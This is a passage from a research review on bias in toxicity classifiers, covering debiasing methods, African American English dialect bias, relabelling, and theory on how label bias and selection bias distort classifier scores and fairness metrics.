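| None | 94.2 | 10.2 ± 1.3 | 64.7 ± 0.8 |
| Learned-Mixin, swear words | 89.7 | 14.0 ± 1.5 | 43.7 ± 3.1 |
| Learned-Mixin, all listed words | 90.4 | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 44.6 ± 1.5 |
| Random third | 94.1 | 9.3 ± 0.7 | 67.2 ± 0.6 |
| AFLite | 93.9 | 11.3 ± 1.1 | 68.0 ± 3.4 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 94.3 | 7.4 ± 1.0 | 64.4 ± 1.4 |
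| DataMaps, hard | 94.5 | 6.3 ± 0.9 | 62.0 ± 1.1 |
| DataMaps, easy | 94.0 | 5.9 ± 0.7 | 60.3 ± 3.8 |

The ensemble built on swear words removed about a third of the false positives on tweets with swear words. However, it raised the false positive rate on tweets with neutral identity terms from 10.2% to 14.0% and lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. One likely reason for the rise is that a model trained to rely less on swear words relies more on other words that often accompany abuse, including identity terms.

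Accuracy fell because swear words are very good evidence of toxicity in these data. The reported rates suggest that about 205 of the 3,236 test tweets containing a swear word were harmless, which would make 94% of these tweets toxic. When Zhou and colleagues put the bias-only model back into the ensemble for testing, accuracy returned to 94.2%. Ignoring swear words helped on a set of 3,000 hand-written sentences, where the ensembles did better than the ordinary classifier, although no model did well. The toxic sentences in that set, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell", contain hardly any swear words.

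Filtering had nearly the opposite effect. Training on the hard examples cut the false positive rate for neutral identity terms to 6.3% with no loss of accuracy, but it barely helped with swear words. AFLite helped with neither identity terms nor swear words, even though its mechanism should suit simple cues like these.

The subset of easy examples links toxic labels more strongly to all three kinds of words than the full data do. For swear words, the correlation rises from 0.67 to 0.77. Yet the classifier trained on this subset had the lowest FPR for neutral identity terms. It also did worse overall on tweets with those terms, so it may have flagged fewer of them, including toxic ones. Weakening a correlation in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a less biased classifier, and a developer has to test the classifier itself.

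For the possibly offensive identity terms, most models had an FPR of 85.7%, and the ensemble built on all the listed words had 71.4%. Zhou and colleagues do not give the number of harmless tweets behind these rates, but the rates and the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, are all consistent with a total of 14. The improvement would then be two tweets, which is too few to show anything about slurs.

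### Dialect and the race of the author

To test for dialect bias, Zhou and colleagues measured the FPR on AAE tweets. They also ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the researchers compared the shares of Black and white users' tweets that were flagged as toxic, assuming that both groups are equally likely to write toxic tweets. The figures are in per cent, and the last column is in percentage points.

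| Method | FPR, AAE tweets | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, Black authors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 7.24 | 12.61 | 5.37 |
| Learned-Mixin, dialect | 16.1 | 7.50 | 12.55 | 5.06 |
| Random third | 16.7 | 8.28 | 13.24 | 4.96 |
| AFLite | 16.8 | 7.32 | 11.64 | 4.33 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 16.0 | 6.75 | 12.17 | 5.42 |
| DataMaps, hard | 13.7 | 6.36 | 11.67 | 5.31 |
| DataMaps, easy | 19.5 | 8.46 | 16.30 | 7.83 |
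| Relabelling | 12.7 | 6.93 | 10.60 | 3.67 |

Training on the hard examples lowered the FPR on AAE tweets from 16.8% to 13.7%, the best result for any filter or ensemble. But the gap in flag rates between Black and white authors only fell from 5.37 to 5.31 points, because the new classifier flagged about 0.9 points fewer tweets from both groups. The relative disparity grew slightly, with Black authors' tweets flagged 1.84 times as often as white authors', up from 1.74.

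Randomly discarding two thirds of the training data narrowed the difference more than this, to 4.96 points, and did slightly better than the ensemble that used a dialect detector. Only AFLite clearly beat the random baseline, but it did not lower the FPR on AAE tweets. Zhou and colleagues report no spread between runs for the author comparison, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The two tests can disagree because dialect is a weak proxy for race. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the dialect detector's probability of AAE and whether the author identified as African American. A method can therefore improve results on tweets the detector recognises as AAE and do little for Black authors in general.

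### Why dialect is harder

Dialects differ in spelling, grammar and vocabulary all at once, so creating a counterpart to an African American English tweet requires translating the whole tweet rather than swapping one word. A dialect detector can supply a group label, but the label applies to the whole text and doesn't show which features the classifier should ignore.

The labels are a bigger obstacle. In the Founta data, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between the detector's probability of AAE and the label "abusive". The correlation with "offensive" was 0.42 in another Twitter dataset, which Davidson and colleagues collected in 2017 by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon. A classifier trained on the Davidson tweets marked 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive white-aligned ones.

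The annotation experiment described earlier supports the view that the labels are wrong, which correlation alone would not prove. The workers, three quarters of whom were white, rated AAE tweets as less offensive when they knew the dialect. Asking them to consider the author's likely race lowered the ratings about as much, and only that instruction significantly changed whether workers were offended themselves.

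Annotators' racist beliefs, as well as their ignorance of the dialect, may affect how they label AAE. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Telling such annotators that a tweet is in AAE might not change their labels.

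These errors limit any method that leaves the labels unchanged. If annotators regularly mark harmless AAE as toxic, training rewards the classifier for doing the same, while the debiasing method discourages it. Identity terms are less of a problem when the labels are mostly right and the data lack harmless examples containing those terms.

### Correcting the labels

Relabelling addresses this problem directly. Zhou and colleagues changed the labels of 954 (12%) of the 8,260 AAE training tweets labelled toxic to harmless, because a classifier judged their GPT-3 translations non-toxic. Training on the corrected labels reduced the gap in flagging rates between Black and white authors by about a third, to 3.67 percentage points. It also gave the lowest FPR on AAE tweets, 12.7%. Black authors were still 1.53 times as likely as white authors to have a tweet flagged.

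The F1 score on the whole test set fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but this may not mean the classifier got worse. The test labels contain the same bias, so a classifier that stops reproducing it scores lower.

Some of the new labels are probably wrong. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed tweets and on average agreed with 84% of the changes. If that rate holds for all 954, about 150 changes are doubtful. The classifiers that classified the translations were trained on the original annotators' labels, so they could repeat any error that does not depend on dialect.

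Zhou and colleagues strongly caution against using the method in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE, and language models sometimes produce toxic text, so a translation may be more or less toxic than the original. They recommend translations written by people, and annotators who speak AAE or have studied it. They add that the method does not work for identity terms, because replacing a minority group with a majority group changes what a sentence means, while an AAE tweet and its translation should mean the same thing.

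The experiment therefore supports correcting labels in general more than this particular method. Even so, crudely correcting the labels of about one in eight AAE tweets labeled toxic helped Black authors more than any of the filters or ensembles did.

### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Adversarial removal should suit dialect because it needs no word list. Xia and colleagues tried it in 2020 on a small network trained on the Founta tweets. The share of non-abusive AAE tweets marked as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. On a separate sample of 20,000 AAE tweets, which they assumed to be harmless, the share marked as abusive fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. They don't give these rates for white-aligned tweets, so the gap between dialects may have shrunk by less than these drops.

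Much of the dialect information stayed in the network. The adversary's accuracy at detecting AAE dropped by at most ten points, and with longer training the toxicity classifier's accuracy fell sharply. Features that mark AAE overlap with features that correlate with the abuse labels, so the network could not discard the dialect features without losing some it needed to classify toxicity.

The method failed on the Davidson tweets, where the error rate on AAE rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones in the test set, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. But the error rate did not improve on the larger sample either, going from 23.7% to 24.3%. Because so few AAE tweets were labeled harmless, the network had almost no examples of harmless AAE to learn from.

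In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-Based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) found that the balance of the training data affects the results of debiasing. They compared Xia and colleagues' method with gradient negation, which trains the classifier and the adversary together and reverses the adversary's signal when it reaches the main network. They first trained on equal numbers of tweets from each dialect but kept each dialect's original mix of labels. Both methods made the dialect much harder to detect, but the rate at which RoBERTa wrongly labelled AAE tweets abusive hardly changed (8.9% without debiasing, 8.7% and 8.9% with the two methods).

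They then gave both dialects the same mix of labels. This time the rate fell from 10.7% to 8.6% with either method. A possible explanation, from the earlier analysis of adversaries, is that hiding the group pushes the classifier towards equal flag rates, which conflicts with the labels only when their mix differs between groups.

However, Iftimie and Zinn's fairness scores improved partly because the classifier made more mistakes on white-aligned tweets. The rate at which it wrongly labelled these tweets hateful rose from 2.3% to 5.8% with Xia and colleagues' method and to 3.0% with gradient negation. For AAE tweets, the rate rose from 1.5% to 4.4% and 3.4%, respectively.

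The opposite approach is to use the dialect explicitly, with a separate classifier for AAE. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) first ran an ordinary BERT classifier. If it classified a tweet as toxic and a detector identified the tweet as AAE, a second BERT classifier made the final decision. They trained this second classifier first on many unlabelled AAE tweets, then on only the labelled AAE tweets in the toxicity data.

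On the Founta tweets, the FPR for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3%. Annotators labelled only about 17 of the 117 AAE test tweets harmless, so the average improvement is less than one tweet. The combined system still flagged AAE tweets 3.2 times as often as tweets in standard English, roughly the same ratio as in the labels, where 84% of the AAE tweets and 26% of the others are toxic. Better dialect information did not stop the second model from reproducing the disparity in the labels it learned from.

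Halevy and colleagues argue that the FPR is a poor test for dialect bias because it is calculated only on tweets that annotators marked as harmless. They read 17 AAE tweets that their system had misclassified according to the labels, and concluded that annotators had mislabeled six of them. They therefore also compared how often the classifier flags each dialect, which doesn't depend on those labels.

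### Other indirect cues to the author

AAE is only one way a text can reveal its author. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) studied the race, gender and age of people who wrote tweets. In one example, a classifier judged a cheerful message positive when it contained "Yes" and "going", but negative when it contained "Yup" and "goin".

The researchers deliberately created the bias by giving one group four positive examples for every negative one in each training set, and the other group the reverse. As the imbalance grew, the words the classifier relied on overlapped more with those that predict the author's group. This is good evidence that the classifier had learned indirect cues, since the tweets did not identify their authors.

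The table shows the difference in FPR between the two groups, in percentage points, for one type of network. "Added texts" means the researchers added real tweets until both groups had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. "Word weights" is their own method, which learns a weight for each word so that the classifier can do its task but an adversary cannot identify the group.

| Task and attribute | None | Added texts | Reweighting | Word weights |
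|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tweet mention another user? Race | 32.7 | 1.3 | 24.7 | 3.6 |
| The same task, gender | 11.6 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| The same task, age | 15.0 | 3.7 | 16.5 | 7.3 |
| Happy or sad? Race | 23.6 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Hate speech? Race | 78.6 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 76.0 |

Adding texts nearly eliminated the gap in false positive rate in detecting mentions of other users. In sentiment classification, it reduced the gap in false negative rate from 41.5 to 3.9 points but left most of the gap in false positive rate. In hate speech detection, the gap in false positive rate grew, so the imbalance the researchers introduced cannot be its main cause. The word weights barely reduced that gap.

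Liu and colleagues suggest that balancing sometimes fails because many tweets contain no sign of the author's group and so cannot offset the tweets that do. This may explain part of the remaining gap in sentiment, but not why the hate speech gap grew. Biased labels or differences in what the groups write about could also be responsible, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

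The poor result for reweighting is surprising, because reweighting should break the link between group and label just as adding texts does. With a ratio of four to one, the correct weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the common combinations and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the rare ones. Liu and colleagues estimated their weights with a separate model. In a second type of network, the accuracy and fairness results for sentiment were identical to two decimal places with and without weights. The weights may have had no effect in that test, so it is weak evidence against reweighting, which did reduce the gender gaps in Bias in Bios.

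All these methods require data on each author's group, which platforms often do not record. In 2026, Shao and colleagues developed a method that uses the author's profile text instead. They predicted whether users would give a high score to answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Their method finds the 50 directions in the answers' representations that vary most closely with the representations of the authors' profiles, and removes those directions by the projection described earlier.

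On the programming site Stack Overflow, the method reduced the TPR gap between authors from different countries from 11.5 to 2.0 points. The same kind of projection with the true country labels reduced the gap to 3.4 points. Accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1% with profiles and to 66.8% with labels.

Profiles mention places, employers and qualifications, so they can capture cues that a single country label misses. The profile method also removed more directions than the label method, which may explain part of its advantage. But removing 50 random directions only lowered the gap to 10.8 points, so the choice of directions matters. On the site about the English language, the country gap fell only slightly, from 10.1 points to 9.8 with labels and 9.4 with profiles.

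The method looks promising for indirect cues when the authors' groups are unknown, but Shao and colleagues did not test it on toxicity or dialect, and they left writing style as a possible signal for future work. The method also leaves the training labels unchanged, so it would face the same problem with AAE as the other methods.

### Dialect in newer systems

Dialect bias extends beyond the classifiers of 2019 to 2021. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for AAE text as for standard American English.

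*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which large language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes of African Americans when the text named their race, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it. The difference was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study examined judgments about speakers, not toxicity labels, but it suggests that training can suppress bias tied to identity terms without affecting bias tied to dialect.

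Training with human feedback may even add to the dialect bias. It often relies on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American English than on texts in white mainstream English. The models also often gave the African American English versions lower scores.

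Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested a closely related classification problem. They used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs, that members of the targeted communities had labeled as reclaimed or derogatory. The annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, which readers often cannot confirm from the text alone. Four general language models and four moderation systems then classified the posts.

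The systems agreed little with the annotators, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 overall on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For the n-word, whose reclaimed use is common in AAE, the best score was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, and most systems were less accurate than labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been. Most of the systems date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

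A developer can explain reclaimed language to a prompted model, which is an advantage over BERT. Chance and Chang did this by adding definitions to the prompt, or an exception for reclaimed language to the written policy. F1 rose for four of the six systems that accept such changes and fell for the other two. The moderation system ShieldGemma gained the most, rising from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that ShieldGemma's F1 rose because of this general drop, not because it distinguished the two uses better, and that it became more likely to miss real abuse.

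Language models could also do the relabelling that Zhou and colleagues tried with GPT-3. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) examined about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 people, then had several open models label hate speech in the role of annotators with particular social characteristics. The models' labels were also biased, but in different ways from those of the people they were prompted to imitate. Replacing annotators with a model may therefore introduce different biases into the labels, and speakers of the dialect would still need to check the results.

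## Does the right method depend on how the bias entered the data?

Theory suggests that the right method depends on how the bias entered the data. Label bias and selection bias can both make a group's comments look more toxic than they are, but they distort a classifier's scores differently, so a method that undoes one may overcorrect the other. The relabelling of AAE tweets fits this idea, but nobody knew their true labels. To check whether a method restores the right answer, researchers need data whose bias they know, so they usually take clean data and add the bias themselves. The main studies of this kind use proofs and experiments on artificial, tabular or image data, not text.

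### How the two biases distort the scores

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) imagine a fair world that we can see only through a biased dataset. A good method learns from the biased data but produces the classifier that would be most accurate in the fair world. They assume that the bias depends only on a text's true label and its group. Under label bias, annotators therefore mislabel a fixed share of a group's harmless comments, whatever the comments say. Under selection bias, a fixed share of those comments is missing from the dataset, again regardless of what they say.

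Let p be the true probability that a comment with a certain wording is toxic, and q the probability that the biased data suggest.

- Label bias: q = (1 − b) × p + a × (1 − p), where a is the share of harmless comments labelled toxic and b is the share of toxic comments labelled harmless.
- Selection bias: q/(1 − q) = k × p/(1 − p), where k is the share of toxic comments that the dataset keeps, divided by the share of harmless comments that it keeps.

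Label bias thus changes the probability that a comment is toxic linearly, while selection bias multiplies the odds by a constant. If annotators label 20% of the harmless comments about group A toxic and make no other mistakes, a true probability p becomes q = 0.2 + 0.8p in the data. If instead half of the harmless comments about A are missing, the odds that a comment about A is toxic double.

| True probability | With label bias | With selection bias |
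|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Label bias and selection bias produce similar symptoms. If a classifier has learned these data perfectly and flags every comment it scores above 0.5, it will flag comments about A whose true probability is above 0.375 under label bias, or above 0.33 under selection bias. Raising the threshold for A to 0.60 or 0.67, respectively, would restore the intended cut-off.

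Reweighting can correct selection bias but not label bias. Under selection bias, doubling the weight of the harmless comments about A restores every true probability. Under label bias, suppose 10% of the comments about A are truly toxic but 28% are labeled toxic. A developer who knows the true rate could weight the comments until the toxic share is 10% again. This multiplies the odds by 0.286, which lowers the score of a comment with a true probability of 0.50 from 0.60 to 0.30. The true probability needed for a comment to be flagged rises from 0.375 to 0.72, so the classifier now misses many toxic comments about A. This happens because the weights reduce the influence of correct toxic labels as well as wrong ones.

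### Which fairness criterion fits which bias

Favier and colleagues combine the two biases with two assumptions about the fair world. Under statistical parity, the groups have equal rates of the true label. Under "We're All Equal", texts with the same content are equally likely to be toxic whichever group they concern, though one group may have more toxic texts overall.

Measuring statistical parity under label bias is the simplest case. Wrong labels don't change which texts are in the data, so a given classifier flags the same share of each group in the biased data as it would in unbiased data. If toxic texts are in fact equally common in each group, equal flag rates are the right target.

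With selection bias, the same target can mislead. Suppose 1,000 comments mention group A and 1,000 mention group B. In each group, 200 comments contain a certain insult, and half of those are toxic. The other 800 are harmless. If half of the harmless comments about A are missing from the data, A has 150 comments with the insult and 400 without it. A fair classifier gives every comment with the insult a score of 0.5 and every other comment a score of 0. In the biased data, its average score is 0.136 for A and 0.10 for B, so it appears unfair to A. To close this gap without changing B's scores, training would have to lower the score for comments about A that contain the insult from 0.5 to 0.37.

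Favier and colleagues prove that such a gap always remains when selection bias raises only one group's toxic rate, unless the text carries no information about the label. Reweighting avoids the problem because it changes the data instead of forcing equal outputs. In the example, it gives the insult a score of 0.57 for both groups. This is slightly too high because the dataset as a whole still contains too large a share of toxic comments.

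If "We're All Equal" holds, the relation between the two groups' scores can help identify the bias. When the scores of texts about group A are plotted against those of the same texts about group B, label bias produces a straight line, while selection bias produces odds that differ by a constant factor. In principle, a developer could make this plot by swapping the identity terms in comments. However, the classifier's scores would have to match the label frequencies in the biased data, and pairs like "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" would violate the "We're All Equal" assumption.

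Favier and colleagues suggest that hiding the group from the classifier may work in this setting, if the remaining features do not reveal it. The nearest equivalent for text is the placeholder method (blindness), but it only spreads the error across both groups. If half of the comments are about A and annotators mislabel 20% of the harmless comments about A, a comment with a 0.10 true probability of being harmful scores 0.19 whichever group it is about.

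The diagnosis also depends on what one assumes a fair world would look like. In an invented hiring dataset from Favier and colleagues, the favourable label goes to no men with a bachelor's degree, three quarters of those with a master's and all of those with a doctorate. For women, the shares are zero, a half and two thirds. Each share for women is two thirds of the share for men, as would be the case if men and women with the same degree were equally qualified and a third of the qualified women had been rejected. But if men and women are equally often qualified overall, label bias of this kind cannot explain the data, because the men's labels imply that 71% are qualified, while the women's labels allow at most 41%.

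Even when a combination of bias and fair world fits the data, different amounts of bias usually fit equally well, so a developer cannot work out the right thresholds from the biased data alone.

### Equal error rates as a repair

If annotators mislabel harmless comments as toxic at random, the comments they still label harmless are a fair sample of all harmless comments, so a classifier's false positive rate on that sample is correct. Its measured true positive rate is wrong because the comments labelled toxic now include harmless ones.

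In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) use this property to prove when a fairness constraint leads to the best possible classifier. In their model, the data for an advantaged group are unbiased. The data for a disadvantaged group omit some examples that deserve the favourable label, give others the unfavourable label, or do both. Among classifiers that satisfy the constraint on the biased data, training chooses the one with the fewest errors on that data. For a toxicity classifier, the favourable label is "harmless", so their equal opportunity constraint means equal FPRs.

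| Method | Harmless comments missing | Harmless comments mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity (here, equal FPRs) | Recovers the best classifier | Recovers it | Recovers it |
| Equalized odds | Recovers it | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers it | Recovers it | Fails |

The constraint also stops training from giving up on the disadvantaged group. If most of its harmless comments bear the toxic label, the classifier with the fewest apparent errors may flag every comment about the group. Equal FPRs would then force it to flag every comment about the advantaged group too, which costs too many errors if the disadvantaged group is small. When mislabelling is the only bias, the condition is

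(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the comments, η is the error rate of the best classifier and ν is the share of the group's harmless comments that annotators mislabel. With r = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the left side is still 0.51 when ν = 0.8. Without the constraint, training would flag everything about the group once ν exceeded 0.44.

Reweighting succeeds under label bias in Blum and Stangl's model, even though it moved the cut-off to 0.72 in the earlier calculation, because every comment in their model has one of only two true probabilities. The best classifier is equally likely to be wrong about any comment, so with η = 0.1 those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. A cut-off of 0.72 separates them as well as 0.5 does. Real comments also have probabilities in between, and the shift changes how those between 0.5 and 0.72 are classified.

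When both biases occur together, they can cancel out in the rate of positive labels, so reweighting doesn't correct them. Suppose 30 of a group's 120 job applicants are qualified. The dataset mislabels half of those 30 as unqualified and omits 60 of the 90 unqualified applicants. Of the 60 applicants left, 15 are labeled qualified, which matches the true rate of one in four. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, and half of the qualified applicants still have the wrong label.

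The two theories differ over demographic parity. Blum and Stangl reject it for every kind of bias, but their counterexample removes examples from the data. Favier and colleagues point out that when the only bias is mislabelling and the groups have equal base rates, the best classifier still flags equal shares of both groups, so demographic parity does not rule it out.

The proofs assume equal base rates, equal error rates for the best classifier in both groups, and unlimited data. Differences in base rates are the most serious obstacle for toxicity. Suppose that, in both groups, the best classifier is wrong about 10% of the comments it flags and 10% of those it passes as harmless. If it passes 80% of the comments about A and 90% of those about B, its FPR is 2.7% for A and 1.2% for B. Requiring equal FPRs would rule out this classifier even if the data were unbiased.

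Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the equalized odds result on artificial data with three features. They deleted favourable examples of a minority group, trained a model with only seven adjustable weights, and measured how often it made the same decision as the best classifier. Averaged over all levels of deletion, agreement was 83.7% with 300 training examples, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, an ordinary model did better than one constrained to satisfy equalized odds when at most 20% of the minority's favourable examples were missing.

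They then violated the assumptions one at a time. When the base rate was 0.5 for the minority and 0.8 for the majority, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 42.3% of minority examples. Equalized odds also failed when the groups had different rates of label noise. If 40% of the majority's labels and 20% of the minority's are random errors, the best classifier appears to have a TPR of 0.6 for the majority and 0.8 for the minority, so the constraint rules it out. Noise of 40% is extreme, and the sample sizes do not transfer to BERT because a pretrained language model starts with far more knowledge than a seven-weight model. The reason for the failure still applies to BERT, because it follows from the definition of equalized odds.

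### Experiments that add a known bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, varied label bias and selection bias in artificial data where the groups had equal true rates of the positive label. Under label bias, penalizing unequal rates of positive predictions made the classifier fairer and more accurate on the true labels. Under selection bias, both this penalty and reweighting overcompensated, making the classifier unfair to the other group. Favier and colleagues explain this with their theorem that the fair classifier has a gap between groups on the biased data, so a method that removes the gap overcorrects.

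The test does not isolate selection bias, however, because Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% throughout. That may be why reweighting did worse than the theory predicts. But when Favier and colleagues tried reweighting on artificial data with selection bias alone, it still fell short. They suspect that random forests, the type of classifier they used, respond weakly to weights. As expected, an adversarial method did best under label bias and badly under selection bias. There is therefore stronger evidence that output constraints overshoot under selection bias than that reweighting repairs it.

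Wick and colleagues avoided the overshoot by calculating the penalty on unlabelled data that had not gone through the biased selection. The groups' rates of positive predictions then stayed almost equal at every level of selection bias. In NeurIPS's published reviews of their paper, *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer called the assumption that the unlabelled data are fair a critical limitation. A platform has plenty of unlabelled comments, so it could get a representative sample more easily than most users of this method. It would still have to know that the groups' true rates of toxicity were equal. On COMPAS records where the true rates differed, enforcing equality at first reduced accuracy, and it helped only after Wick and colleagues had added a lot of label bias.

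Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the harm from missing data with that from wrong labels. They used five tabular and two medical image datasets and left the test data unchanged. In US census data, where the task was to predict a high income, the TPR was 0.08 higher for men than for women. Removing 80% of the women from the training data raised this gap only to 0.09, and removing all of them raised it to 0.21. Mislabelling only 20% of the high-earning women also raised it to 0.21, and mislabelling all of them raised it to 0.55.

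Results elsewhere were similar but less pronounced. Removing part or all of the disadvantaged group significantly widened the gap in only two of eight comparisons. But Ceccon and colleagues removed people regardless of their label, whereas toxicity data typically lacks examples of one particular combination of group and label. They did not test that kind of shortage, so their result does not rule out harm from selection bias.

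Label bias did the most harm where the other features revealed the group. In the census income data, a separate model predicted gender from those features with an AUC of 0.93. In an employment dataset, the AUC for race was only 0.68, and mislabelling every employed person in the disadvantaged group raised the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09. Removing the most revealing features weakened the effect of wrong labels. A comment that contains the word "Muslim" reveals its group completely, so toxicity data about named groups probably resemble the datasets where label bias did more harm.

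Adding data from a group may even harm that group when the labels are biased. After researchers made 20% of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels wrong, training without the group gave a smaller TPR gap in six of eight comparisons. But the difference exceeded its standard deviation in only one of them, where the gap shrank by 0.13. In that comparison, leaving the group out had seemed to help even before the researchers changed any labels. The experiment is a reason to check labels before collecting more data, but it doesn't justify excluding a group.

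Real datasets can contain several biases at once. *FairSelect* (2026) tested fairness methods on artificial and clinical data. Only a minority of runs with a single method improved the fairness metrics, and many gave no benefit or widened the gaps. Combinations of methods that act at different stages did better on average.

### Scores calculated on biased labels

Most developers have no clean labels for testing, so the bias in their training labels also affects their accuracy and fairness scores. Suppose 1,000 comments mention group A, another 1,000 mention group B, and 200 in each set are toxic. Annotators label the comments about B correctly but mislabel 160 of the 800 harmless comments about A as toxic. A fair classifier flags 80% of the toxic comments and 10% of the harmless ones in both groups. A biased classifier does the same for B, but for A it flags 80% of the comments labelled toxic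 and 10% of the rest.

| Result | Fair classifier, true labels | Fair classifier, biased labels | Biased classifier, true labels | Biased classifier, biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for A | 88.0% | 75.2% | 76.8% | 86.4% |
| TPR gap between A and B | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| FPR gap between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Gap in share flagged | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

On the biased labels, the biased classifier is more accurate and satisfies equalized odds, while the fair one has a large TPR gap. A developer who relied on those scores would choose the wrong classifier. (A classifier can copy the annotators' errors like this only if something in the text predicts them, as dialect does.)

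Wick and colleagues found the same reversal in their experiments. Fairer classifiers looked less accurate when scored on the biased labels but were more accurate when scored on the true ones. The researchers conclude that biased test labels can produce the often reported trade-off between fairness and accuracy, provided that the groups really are equal.

Human labels can produce this effect too. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) used records of 856 students whose exam results were known. In an earlier study, researchers had primed annotators to be biased against male students, then asked them to predict who would pass. Several standard fairness methods scored better than the paper's own method on the annotators' labels, but worse on the real exam results.

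Testing against biased labels can reverse the apparent direction of an error. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a model learned to outline objects from annotations that systematically cut off their edges. Its outlines were smaller than the true objects but larger than the biased annotations, so a test against those annotations would make the outlines look too large.

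The source of the bias affects which metrics we can trust. If annotators randomly mislabel some harmless comments but no others, flag rates and FPRs remain correct but TPRs and accuracy do not. If the test set is missing a random subset of a group's harmless comments, TPRs and FPRs both remain correct, because each is calculated only from comments with the same label. Flag rates and precision change, as in the example where a fair classifier seemed to score A's comments too high. Developers therefore have more reason to rely on error rates if they suspect selection bias, and more reason to look at flag rates if they suspect label bias.

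When carefully labelled data from a disadvantaged group is scarce, Ceccon and colleagues advise using it for testing first and training second. They also propose a warning sign that needs no clean labels, which is whether a classifier is worse at ranking favourable examples above unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group. In most datasets, this measure rose as they added more label bias, but the rise was barely noticeable in COMPAS. The same sign would appear if the group's texts were harder to classify for reasons other than label bias.

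### What must hold for text

The theory fits identity terms better than dialect. A shortage of harmless comments containing the word "gay" matches the model of selection bias reasonably well if the available harmless comments resemble the missing ones.

When annotators mislabel dialect, their mistakes depend on the wording. An average error rate of 20% on harmless AAE tweets could mean that annotators mislabel 90% of the tweets containing a certain phrase and very few of the others. A classifier would then give a harmless tweet with that phrase a score of about 0.90, far above the corrected threshold of 0.60. Neither a threshold for the whole group nor weights based on group and label can fix this. The developer has to correct the labels of tweets with the phrase or model the annotators' mistakes in more detail.

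Adriaensen and colleagues do the latter by combining a classifier that predicts the true label with a written rule for how the bias changes it. In the earlier example, the rule would turn a prediction of p into 0.2 + 0.8p. Training fits only the changed prediction to the annotators' labels, and the finished classifier uses p. Unlike a parity constraint, this can preserve a real difference between groups. In artificial data whose groups had different true rates, the method came close to the correct difference, while the methods with fixed constraints removed it.

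The rule needs error rates from outside the biased data, because that data alone cannot uniquely determine both the error rates and the classifier. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest estimating them from a small sample that has both biased and unbiased labels. Small mistakes in the estimate did little harm in their artificial data. For AAE tweets, speakers of the dialect could relabel some of the existing data to create such a sample.

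One error rate per group may still be too crude. In a test on celebrity photographs, Adriaensen and colleagues corrected errors in the label "mouth slightly open", which annotators had applied inconsistently. Correcting for errors linked to smiling, blurred images and high cheekbones together worked much better than correcting for any one of them alone. A similar correction for dialect might need separate error rates for many phrases, and a small relabelled sample would contain few examples of each.

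## Is it better to debias the language model or the task data?

In most experiments, debiasing the task data works better. Removing stereotypes from a language model such as BERT before training has had little consistent effect on the finished classifier's errors, while swapping identity terms in the training texts has often narrowed the gaps between groups. However, the best results for swapping come from a test set that also contains swapped texts, so its advantage may be smaller on ordinary comments.

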